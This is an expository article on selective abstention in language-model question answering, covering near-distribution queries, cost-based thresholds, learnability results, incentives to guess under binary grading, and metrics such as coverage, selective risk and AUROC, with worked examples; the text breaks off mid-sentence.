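# Selective abstention by language models and how it is evaluated on near-distribution queries

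## What selective abstention is and which queries count as near-distribution

Selective abstention means that a question-answering system answers some queries and declines others, with the aim of declining only those it should not answer. The system may be a language model on its own or a language model with a filter in front of it. A system that declines everything never errs and is no use to anyone; one that answers everything will produce some confident errors. So the difficulty is all in the sorting. Sorting is easy when the queries to decline look nothing like the queries to answer. It becomes hard with near-distribution queries, which the system ought to decline although they closely resemble, in wording or meaning, the ones its builders meant it to answer. ("Distribution" here is the statistician's word for the range of queries a system expects and how often each kind turns up.)

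A hospital might build an assistant on obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a fixed store of documents for each question and the language model writes its answer from them. One user asks how to manage diabetes in pregnancy, which the guidelines cover. Another asks about personal finance. A third wants to apply the pregnancy-specific diabetes protocol to an adult who is not pregnant. Almost any filter will catch the finance question. The third query is near-distribution because it shares most of its vocabulary with the first, but the guidelines don't cover it. The search step will probably return the pregnancy passages, and the model can then write a fluent answer based on guidance meant for pregnant patients.

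Both out-of-scope cases come from *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* by Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025). They regard the nearby kind as the hazardous one because it resembles in-scope material and so can prompt persuasive but unsafe answers. Their other examples include paediatric gynaecology questions put to a system trained only on adult care, and cancer questions that need dosing or trial evidence the documents do not contain.

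### Grounds for declining

The label "should decline" means little until somebody gives the ground for it, and there are at least four.

Some questions are unanswerable because they are too ambiguous or ask about something no person or model could know. This reason to abstain comes from the question itself, so it applies to every system.

Other questions are sound, but the supplied documents do not contain the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, describes two datasets that create such cases without changing the question. Natural Questions pairs some of its questions with insufficient context. MuSiQue, whose questions require several paragraphs to answer, removes the supporting paragraphs, and the same question becomes answerable when they are restored.

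A system may also abstain because a topic is outside the scope set by whoever runs it. The question about the non-pregnant adult has a sound answer, and a large general model may well give it. The hospital still has reason to want the assistant to decline it, since nobody has validated the assistant on such patients.

Finally, a model may abstain because it cannot answer the question correctly. Which questions these are differs from model to model, and they are usually identified by trial. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem five times. They counted an open-ended mathematics problem as within the model's ability if any attempt succeeded, but required three correct attempts for multiple-choice science, where guessing succeeds more often. They also repeated the trials after training, because training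 a model to judge its own ability can change that ability and make the old labels inaccurate.

Wen and colleagues also count refusing harmful requests as a branch of abstention, under the heading of human values. These refusals serve a different purpose, which is to prevent the harm a correct answer would do.

The same response can be scored in opposite ways depending on which of these grounds is used to label the query. If the assistant answers the question about the non-pregnant adult correctly, its response counts as a failure when labels are based on scope but a success when they are based on the model's knowledge. Two abstention results are therefore comparable only if their labels use the same ground, and differences in labeling may explain much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

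### Scores, thresholds and who does the declining

Most designs compute an abstention score and compare it with a threshold. Wen and colleagues describe the general case with three scores, each with its own threshold: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. The system declines if any score falls below its threshold. It therefore declines a query that scores too low on answerability even when the model is confident, which is the right behavior for the hospital assistant.

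The score can come from a detector, a separate model used only to compute it. The detector that Shankar and colleagues built runs before the language model writes anything. It starts from an embedding of the query, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A small neural network turns the embedding into a single value, which they call an energy, and only queries with energy below a threshold go to the language model. They set the threshold using a validation set, a batch of labelled queries kept apart from the training data, and left it fixed for the final test. Other detectors run after the model has produced one or more candidate answers and check those for signs of error, such as answers that disagree in meaning. This takes more time and computing.

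Alternatively, the language model can decline in its own words. Its training and prompt then determine how readily it declines, and no one sees a score or sets a threshold. Sometimes an instruction is enough to make a model abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no supporting context supplied. Three OpenAI models declined none of them by default. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. These are old models. A larger limitation is that every question called for declining, so a system that refused to answer anything would have had a perfect score.

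An evaluator also has to recognise when a prose response is a refusal. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses another language model for this. The grader is instructed to count "I don't know" as abstention, as well as a response that points out a problem in the question, but not one that answers the question as written without enough caveats. The grader decides how many caveats are enough. Wen and colleagues allow for partial abstention, where the model says it doesn't know but guesses anyway. A strict grader and a lenient one will count these responses differently.

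Yang and colleagues use an approach between a separate detector and a refusal in prose, in which the model itself outputs a decision to solve or delegate a problem before attempting it. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that matched the labels from the repeated trials. On mathematics, the trained models scored 0.84 to 0.85 on macro F1, where 1 means every decision was right. Separate probes and add-on adapters, which leave the solver unchanged, scored 0.62 to 0.73. The gap was smaller on science questions, at 0.66 to 0.67 against 0.51 to 0.56. A separate detector is convenient, but these results suggest it isn't always more accurate.

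### When declining pays

Where should the threshold go? Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, and so the rule is to answer when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

When *k* = 1, an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, and the threshold is 1/2. When *k* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A system that is 60% likely to be right should therefore answer when *k* = 1, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and abstain when *k* = 3, where answering would lose an average of 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *k* = 0, which lowers the threshold to zero and makes any guess with some chance of being right worth making.

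Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the same calculation backwards. They pick the confidence *t* they want from the model, set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), and propose to state both in the test's instructions, much as some national examinations have announced negative marking to candidates. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 their text prints a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3, in agreement with the case worked above.)

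The idea is much older than language models. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) let a machine that reads printed characters reject a character, and assigned penalties to its decisions in advance. The standard reference for the reject option is Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the best rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Textbooks usually state the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. The machine should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*, which is 0.8 when *c* = 0.2. This is equivalent to the threshold *k*/(1 + *k*). Compared with rejecting, a right answer gains 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.8, so *k* is 4 and the threshold is again 0.8.

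*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes that an abstention score need not be a true probability. At this threshold, a 0.88 chance of being right leads to the same decision as a 0.96 chance. An energy score is therefore enough, provided it puts queries on the correct side of the threshold.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave selective prediction its modern form. It defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes the prediction and one that decides whether to release it. Two quantities describe the system: its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its risk (the error rate among those answers). The designer trades one against the other.

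Their analysis assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same source, which is not guaranteed for the hospital assistant. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A system rejects for ambiguity when the input falls in a region where the correct label is uncertain, and for novelty when it falls where there was little or no training data. The finance question is clearly novel. The question about the non-pregnant adult fits neither category well, because its wording is close to plenty of training material and its answer need not be in doubt.

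The rule also stops helping here, because it assumes that someone can estimate *p*. A model that mistakes the unfamiliar question for a familiar one will estimate *p* too high and answer. The reason for declining matters too, because if the assistant may answer only from its documents, a true answer they don't support has to count as wrong.

### Four meanings of "near"

"Resembles" can mean several things, and researchers have made it precise in different ways.

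One criterion for nearness is embedding distance, where a query is near if its embedding lies close to those of in-scope queries. Another is shared topic, as with a paediatric gynaecology question put to a system for adult gynaecology. A third is minimal editing, where changing a few words of an answerable question makes it unanswerable or out of scope. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, contains questions modified to be unanswerable. Shankar and colleagues had a language model keep a question's structure and intent but replace its gynaecological terms with counterparts from other specialties, such as "uterus" with "prostate" or the blood marker CA-125 with PSA. The fourth is position in a taxonomy, where a near query falls in a neighbouring branch of a tree of subjects. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) comes closest to this one. It makes a legal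 question unanswerable by removing the passage that holds the answer along with that passage's whole topic family, but it uses the grouping to decide what to delete, not to rank queries.

These definitions can disagree. The prostate question differs from an in-scope question by a few words but belongs to a different specialty. MedMCQA, a collection of medical questions across many subjects, shares the hospital assistant's broad topic, but Shankar and colleagues put it in their easy pool alongside SQuAD, which is not a medical dataset.

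Embedding distance can itself be defined in more than one way. The legal study deleted the relevant material, replaced it with ten other passages chosen at random or by one of four search methods, and measured how often the system correctly declined to answer.

| How the ten passages were chosen | Correctly declined |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe (an older embedding built from word vectors) | 90.0% |
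| Contriever (a neural text embedding) | 76.8% |
| BM25 (word matching, no embedding) | 74.0% |
| Nomic (a neural text embedding) | 73.8% |

Plain word matching produced cases as hard as those from the neural embeddings, while GloVe, which is also an embedding, mostly returned passages so clearly unrelated that they caused little trouble. The comparison varies how near the passages are and keeps the question fixed, so the figures do not transfer directly to queries that are themselves near or far. They do show that "close in embedding space" is an incomplete description unless the embedding is specified.

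### Negatives, hard and easy

Developers need examples of queries to decline, called negatives, to train and test a detector or model. Examples of in-scope queries are called positives. Hard negatives are near-distribution, like the prostate question, while easy negatives are far from anything the system should answer, like the finance question. Shankar and colleagues used both hard and easy negatives to train their detector for women's health.

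Whoever chooses the negatives, the questions a system should decline, decides what the test measures, and can go wrong in two ways. The first is to label a question "should decline" when the system could answer it correctly. This risk is higher for negatives that closely resemble answerable questions, because a small edit to an answerable question often produces another answerable question. Whether the label is wrong depends on why the system is supposed to decline. A general model may know a great deal about PSA, so a gynaecology question edited to ask about PSA would be mislabelled in a test of what the model knows, but correctly labelled in a test of whether it keeps to gynaecology.

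An example labeled "hard" may not be difficult, because the label usually describes how someone made or selected the example. The legal study classified its GloVe cases as hard negatives along with the rest, but the system correctly declined nine in ten of the GloVe cases.

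## Theoretical arguments for why nearby queries are hard to separate

Some negatives that researchers call hard turn out to be easy, so closeness alone cannot fully explain why detectors fail. Four arguments connect closeness to failure. The smoothness argument concerns how quickly a score can change from one query to the next, and the overlap argument concerns the best that any detector could do. The critique of density scores is that many detectors measure the wrong quantity. The incentive argument concerns what a model gains by guessing. These arguments rest on different premises, so a remedy for the problem one describes may do nothing for the others.

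### Smoothness

Suppose a detector computes its abstention score *s* from the query's embedding alone, and the score can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between embeddings. (Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant.) For two queries *x* and *y* at distance *d*,

|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*.

Suppose *L* is 2 and the hospital assistant declines any query that scores above 0.5. The question about managing diabetes in pregnancy scores 0.3, so the assistant answers it. If the question about the non-pregnant adult lies 0.05 away, it can score at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4, so the assistant answers that too. The finance question is 0.8 away and could score as high as 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.9, so the bound allows the assistant to decline it.

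However, *L* is not fixed. To raise the nearby question's score to 0.6 while its neighbour's stays at 0.3, the score must change by 0.3 over a distance of 0.05, which requires an *L* of at least 6. A neural network can be that steep, and labelled hard negatives can teach it where the score should rise. But a harmless rewording of the pregnancy question might also move its embedding by 0.05, and the score could then jump to 0.6 and cause over-abstention. A good detector's score has to change sharply in the direction that separates pregnant from non-pregnant patients and stay nearly flat in the directions that only change the wording. Whether an embedding keeps those directions separate depends on its training.

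Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove results that similarly depend on distance. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, and the learner sees no examples of them during training. If they always lie more than a known distance τ from the expected inputs, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and decline the rest, and this works with enough examples. If the two groups merely don't overlap, no method works in every case, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries. Nobody can guarantee a minimum distance for near-distribution queries.

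However, Garov and Chaudhuri show that a learner can separate the two groups without a gap between them if the density of either group changes gradually enough. That group must then thin out towards the border, leaving few of its members close to the other group. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data have helpful properties of this sort.

### Overlap

Better training can make a detector steeper. It cannot help where answerable and should-decline queries occupy the same region of the representation. Write *a*(*x*) for the density of answerable queries at point *x*, *b*(*x*) for the density of should-decline queries, and π for the share of all queries that the system should decline. At each point the best policy is to side with the heavier group, and the lighter group supplies the errors. Adding these up over all points gives the Bayes error, the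 lowest error rate any detector can reach:

*E* = ∫ min{(1 − π) *a*(*x*), π *b*(*x*)} d*x*.

In a one-dimensional example, answerable queries follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and should-decline queries follow one centred on 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds of query are equally common. The best detector declines everything above 1, where the curves cross, and errs on 15.9% of queries. If the second centre moves to 0.5, the best detector errs on 40.1% of queries, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

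The best threshold also depends on the mix of queries. With centres of 0 and 2 again, if the system should decline only one query in ten, the threshold with the fewest errors moves up from 1 to about 2.1. Total error falls to 7%, but the detector now lets through 54% of the queries it should decline. A hospital that fears unsafe answers can give those errors more weight and lower the threshold, but the system will then decline more queries that it should answer.

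Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, looked for overlap in image models. One small network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and they then showed it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats, since nothing in the training had required features that separate the two. A standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen should-decline input gets a higher abstention score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, and 0.5 is chance.)

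Li and colleagues also built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups, unlike ordinary detectors. Even with features from the largest model they tested, it fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of near images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better on the same features.

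Bayes error is a property of a representation, not of the queries themselves. A network that has learned about dogs, for example, can easily tell them from cats. No further processing of an embedding can lower its Bayes error, but a detector that uses the full text or the language model's internal states may find a difference that the embedding lost.

Retrieved evidence can add information that the query doesn't contain. The MuSiQue questions have the same wording whether or not their supporting paragraphs are present. For a detector that reads only the question, the curves *a* and *b* are therefore identical, and if answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, any such detector will be wrong half the time. A detector that also reads the paragraphs has information that could help it distinguish the two cases. Labelled hard negatives, by contrast, help a detector approach the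 Bayes error but can't lower that error.

Sometimes neither the question nor the documents contain the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Only the user knows which kind they meant, so the system would have to ask.

### Density as the wrong quantity

A model that declines whatever looks unusual will wrongly answer some questions and wrongly decline others. It would answer questions about both Einstein's birthday and a private citizen's because their phrasing is very common, though it may know only Einstein's. It would decline a misspelt, rambling question about diabetes in pregnancy because the wording is rare, even though clinical guidelines cover the question well.

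What the system needs is the probability that a given query belongs to the should-decline group. By Bayes' rule this is

*P*(decline | *x*) = π *b*(*x*) / [π *b*(*x*) + (1 − π) *a*(*x*)],

which depends on the ratio of *b* to *a*. A density detector estimates *a* alone. Li and colleagues illustrate the mistake with the same two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2. The answerable density is equal at −2 and +2, so a density detector treats the two points alike. But at +2 the should-decline density is 7.4 times the answerable one, and at −2 it is about a four-hundredth of it.

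The loss is easy to work out for bell curves at various distances, again with equal shares.

| Distance between centres | Bayes error | AUROC using the ratio | AUROC using the answerable density only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.760 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The density detector performs almost as well as the right score at a distance of 4. At 0.5 it barely beats chance, although the right score still does so by a fair margin.

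The critique also implies that a density model can get better at detection by fitting the answerable data worse. In the bell-curve example, the model that detects best is centred far to the left and fits the answerable data about as badly as possible. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real image features, where detection steadily improved as they deliberately worsened a density model's fit.

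If should-decline queries are spread evenly over the space, *b* is constant, and ranking queries by low density is the same as ranking them by the ratio. This assumption is tolerable for far queries, which can be about anything, but it fails for near-distribution queries because they cluster near the answerable ones.

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to classifiers whose uncertainty serves as the abstention score. That uncertainty measures doubt about which label to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples. It accepted more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI, whereas a random score would have accepted 95% of each.

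The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so BART may well have answered many of the examples correctly. If the reason to decline is that the model would be wrong, those examples are mislabelled as ones it should decline.

A detector trained on labelled negatives avoids much of this problem because it can estimate the ratio directly, but how much it avoids depends on which negatives the developer has. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A filter for the hospital assistant trained with finance questions as its negatives would have much the same problem with the question about the non-pregnant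 adult.

### Learning without examples to decline

Developers often have plenty of answerable queries but no reliable sample of unanswerable ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a detector can be learned from in-distribution data alone. They require the detector's expected error to approach the lowest its class of models allows as the number of training examples grows, at a single rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

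With no restriction on those pairs, no learner meets the standard unless its class of models contains only one accept-or-decline rule. This is because of overlap. In the bell curve example, the best threshold was 1 when the system should decline half the queries and 2.1 when it should decline a tenth, and a learner can't tell which case applies from training data made up entirely of answerable queries.

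Forbidding overlap does not rescue the learner. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable when the class of models

- has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns the class can fit;
- contains, for every possible input, some rule that would decline it;
- has no upper limit on how many inputs its rules can accept.

Typical neural networks working on continuous embeddings fit this description. Garov and Chaudhuri later showed that the negative result still holds without the restrictions on the class of models, even when the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

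Detection is learnable under some conditions. If familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap and the detector is a fully connected neural network, detection is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Text meets that condition because only finitely many queries fit under any length limit, but there are so many that the guarantee has no practical value. When there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, and inputs stay within a bounded range, learning requires a single rule that is close to optimal both for the familiar data and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues call this condition compatibility.

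These theorems all concern guarantees across a family of cases, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular hospital's queries. They also assume that the learner never sees an example it should decline, so they do not apply when a developer has labelled hard negatives, at least for queries that resemble those negatives.

### The incentive to guess

Even a model that could recognise a near-distribution query might answer it anyway. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading, and the tenth, WildBench, offers only partial credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy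 incentivizes hallucinations*.

The incentive to guess is strongest where a guess looks plausible. When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains an average of *p* points over abstaining. Picking a birthday at random gains 1/365, or about 0.003. If a model reuses the answer to a neighbouring question and is right one time in three, it gains 0.33, over a hundred times as much. Training that rewards points will reinforce reusing nearby answers far more than guessing at random.

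Grading errors can increase the reward for guessing. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. If a grader marks a share *q* of wrong answers as correct, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* at one third and *q* at 0.1, the expected score is 0.4. Presumably *q* is higher for wrong answers that sound right.

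The theorem covers only questions that have a right answer. A test that gives credit for declining unanswerable questions is not binary in the sense the theorem requires. Extending the argument to near-distribution queries requires assuming that a model that has learned to guess on difficult answerable questions will also guess on questions that look like them. This seems likely, but the theorem does not prove it.

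Kalai and colleagues have another result, about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training. Take a pile of statements that is half true and half random error, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test misclassifies a share *m* of the pile, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

2*m* − *v* − δ.

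Here *v* is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cutoff. For birthdays there are two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so *v* is about 0.005. A model that misclassifies 10% of the pile must then have an error rate of at least 19.5% minus δ. Sorting true birthdays from false ones is itself a near-neighbour problem, because they differ only in the date.

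When facts follow no pattern, the bound depends on what fraction of them appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the expected error rate is at least about 20% for very large training sets. The full theorem subtracts a correction of nearly 12 percentage points at a million training examples and 1.5 at a hundred million.

In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but they argue that developers build models to score well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about grading but also attributes hallucinations to training on human feedback, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the statistical account alongside a proof that no language model can match every computable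 truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues counter claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it lacks most of a language model's abilities.

Better incentives don't give a model better information, which is the more serious difficulty for near-distribution queries. Even when a test penalises errors, a model that treats an unfamiliar question as a familiar one will still overestimate its chance of being right. Retrieval may correct that estimate if the search returns the right evidence and the model detects what is missing. But Kalai and colleagues point out that binary grading still rewards guessing when the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

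### How much real queries overlap

These arguments cannot establish how many real queries that a model should decline lie in the same region as answerable ones. Calculating the Bayes error requires the densities of both groups, which nobody can specify for the questions users actually ask. Experiments can only bound the overlap from above. Good separation by a detector shows that the groups overlap little in its representation, but poor separation may be due to either overlap or a poor detector.

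The choice of dataset can greatly change the estimate. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of five open models, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads a question. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 0.87, so much of the separation was possible from the words alone.

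CREPE is a harder test because both groups of questions come from the same Reddit forum. The questions to decline are the ones that rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier scored 0.59 on CREPE, and the hidden-state classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, scored 0.74 to 0.78.

If the two groups were equally common and normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of about 0.76 would correspond to means one standard deviation apart and a Bayes error of roughly 31%. Real hidden states are less regular than this, and a false assumption in the query is only one reason for a model to decline. No one knows how much of that 31% a better detector could remove.

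## How abstention is scored, with worked examples

AUROC measures how well a score ranks queries. Wagner's best classifiers reached about 0.76 on the Reddit questions, but that figure doesn't show how many queries a system would answer or how many of those answers would be wrong. Those numbers depend on the threshold and the quality of the answers, and evaluators have other measures for them. These measures can lead to sharply different comparisons of the same two systems, as an invented example shows.

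Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, of which the system can answer 800 and should decline 200. Model B answers everything. Model A is the same language model with a filter in front of it, so whenever A answers, it gives the same answer as B.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, answerable queries | 630 | 70 | 100 | 800 |
| Model A, should-decline queries | 0 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
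| Model B, answerable queries | 700 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| Model B, should-decline queries | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Any answer to a should-decline query counts as wrong, which is why two cells in the first column are zero.

### Measures that come straight from the counts

Model A's results on the six most common measures are:

- Coverage, the share of all queries that the system answers: 780/1,000 = 78%.
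- Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong: 150/780 = 19.2%.
- Abstention recall, the share of should-decline queries that the system declines: 120/200 = 60%.
- Abstention precision, the share of refusals that fall on should-decline queries: 120/220 = 54.5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 0.57.
- Over-abstention, the share of answerable queries that the system declines: 100/800 = 12.5%.

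Model B never declines, so its coverage is 100%, its recall and over-abstention rate are both zero, and its precision is undefined. Its selective risk is 30%.

Coverage is the share of queries a model answers, regardless of which ones. A filter that declined 220 queries at random would match A's coverage of 78%, but it would decline only 44 of the 200 queries it should decline and leave selective risk at 30%. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their fine-tuned models. It chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself, almost exactly the 81.8% it was able to solve, yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right.

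Selective risk has the opposite weakness. It is zero for a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 999. Recall is measured only on the 200 unanswerable queries, and over-abstention only on the 800 answerable ones.

F1 combines precision and recall but doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The F1 a system gets by declining everything also rises with the share of queries that should be declined. In this example, such a system has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, for an F1 of 0.33. If half the queries had to be declined, it would score 0.67, and Model A, with its recall and over-abstention unchanged, would score 0.70. Wen and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend reporting several.

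### Answerability and correctness

Of the 100 answerable queries that A declined, B got 70 right and 30 wrong. Were those 30 refusals mistakes?

If the label describes the query, the 30 abstentions were mistakes, because each query has an answer that a better model would have given. If the label describes what this model can do, they were good decisions, because A would otherwise have given 30 more wrong answers. Counting them as correct abstentions raises A's precision from 54.5% to 68.2% (150/220), though its behaviour hasn't changed.

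Recall, by contrast, falls from 60% to 50%. By the correctness standard, A should have declined all 300 queries that B got wrong, but it declined 150 of them. F1 barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.58, so a reader could not tell from F1 that the standard had changed.

Some formulas mix the two standards. In the abstention recall formula that Wen and colleagues print, the numerator counts only refusals of should-decline queries, but the denominator counts every should-decline query plus every wrong answer to an answerable one. For Model A this gives 120/270, or 44.4%. The 70 wrong answers count against A as missed chances to abstain, but A gets no credit for the 30 wrong answers it avoided. So a reader might see 60%, 50% or 44.4% reported as the "abstention recall" of one system on one test.

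Answerability labels make it easy to compare models, because every model should decline the same queries. Correctness labels suit a developer who wants to test whether a particular model declines the queries it would get wrong, but a more capable model will then have fewer queries to decline.

### The price of a wrong answer

Which of the two models is better? Under the scoring rule used earlier, where a wrong answer costs *k* points, the totals are

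A: 630 − 150*k*  
B: 700 − 300*k*.

B scores higher when *k* is below 70/150, or 0.47, and A scores higher above that. The earlier rule for when to decline gives the same threshold. The model would have been right 70 times in 220, or 31.8% of the time, on the queries that A declined. Answering at that accuracy raises the score only if *k*/(1 + *k*) is below 0.318, which means *k* is below 0.47.

Ordinary accuracy sets *k* at 0, and B wins by 700 to 630. At *k* = 1, A wins by 480 to 400. Dividing those totals by the number of queries gives 0.48 and 0.40, a measure that Wen and colleagues call effective reliability. At *k* = 3, the penalty that matches a confidence target of 75%, A scores 180 and B scores −200. Once *k* passes 4.2, A's total is negative too, so a system that declines every query beats both with a score of 0.

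Developers make the same choice when they train a model. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that a common training reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer is the *k* = 1 case, which fixes the threshold at 0.5. They find this too rigid and propose a reward of 1 − 2*p* for abstaining, where *p* is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. The average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so abstaining still has the higher reward only when *p* is below 0.5. The change affects how strongly training pushes the model to answer easy questions and abstain on difficult ones.

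### When few queries call for a refusal

In the example, a fifth of the queries should be declined, but a hospital's real traffic might contain far fewer of these. If the share is 5% and A declines each kind of query at the same rate as before, then out of 1,000 queries it correctly declines 60% of 50, which is 30, and wrongly declines 12.5% of 950, which is about 119. Its precision drops from 54.5% to 20.2%, so about four in five of its refusals are for queries it should have answered.

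If π is the share of queries to decline, *r* is recall and *o* is over-abstention, then

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*o*].

This lets anyone convert a test result to the traffic they expect, provided the queries of each kind resemble those in the test. Recall and over-abstention stay the same, but precision and F1 must be recalculated for the new mix of queries. A report that gives only F1 on a test with many negatives therefore omits the figures an operator needs most, which are recall and over-abstention.

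The comparison between the two models also changes at a 5% share. The declined queries now include about 83 that the model would have answered correctly and 66 that it would have got wrong, so A beats B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.27 points, up from 0.47. The models are the same, but refusing is less worthwhile because the filter now mostly stops answerable queries.

### Measures that use every threshold

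All of these numbers measure performance at a single threshold. A researcher comparing detectors usually wants to know how good the underlying score is across all thresholds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. The curve plots the share of should-decline queries caught against the share of answerable queries wrongly declined, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random should-decline query ranks above a random answerable one, with ties counting half. If A's filter gave only a yes or a no, it would order 60% × 87.5% = 52.5% of such pairs correctly, tie on 42.5% and reverse 5%. Its AUROC would be 0.525 + 0.2125, or about 0.74.

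AUROC does not depend on how common should-decline queries are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not show how many refusals will be mistaken. It also does not depend on the threshold, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly set. AUROC can rise because confidence falls on queries that should be declined, or because it rises more on legitimate queries than on those. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied a collection of 400,000 scanned pages sorted into sixteen categories, such as letter and invoice, with about 10.5% of the labels wrong. They compared nine classifiers trained on the original labels with versions trained on corrected labels. In eight of the nine pairs, the corrected version was better at separating documents that fit the categories from documents that fit none. Yet every retrained model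 was on average more confident about the documents that fit none. In the five image classifiers, confidence on the legitimate documents had risen further. If the threshold stayed the same, such a model would probably accept more documents that it should set aside.

Researchers also use the name AUROC for a different quantity, in which each pair consists of a wrong answer and a right one. Wen and colleagues define this version, which uses labels of correctness instead of answerability.

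AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Unlike AUROC, it changes with the share of should-decline queries, because precision does. A score that carries no information gets an AUPR equal to the share of positives. If should-decline queries are the positive class, that is 0.20 in the example and 0.05 when they make up 5% of traffic. If answerable queries are the positive class, those baselines become 0.80 and 0.95. An AUPR of 0.85 could therefore be far better than chance or little better, so readers need to know the positive class and its share to interpret it.

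FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It too has two meanings:

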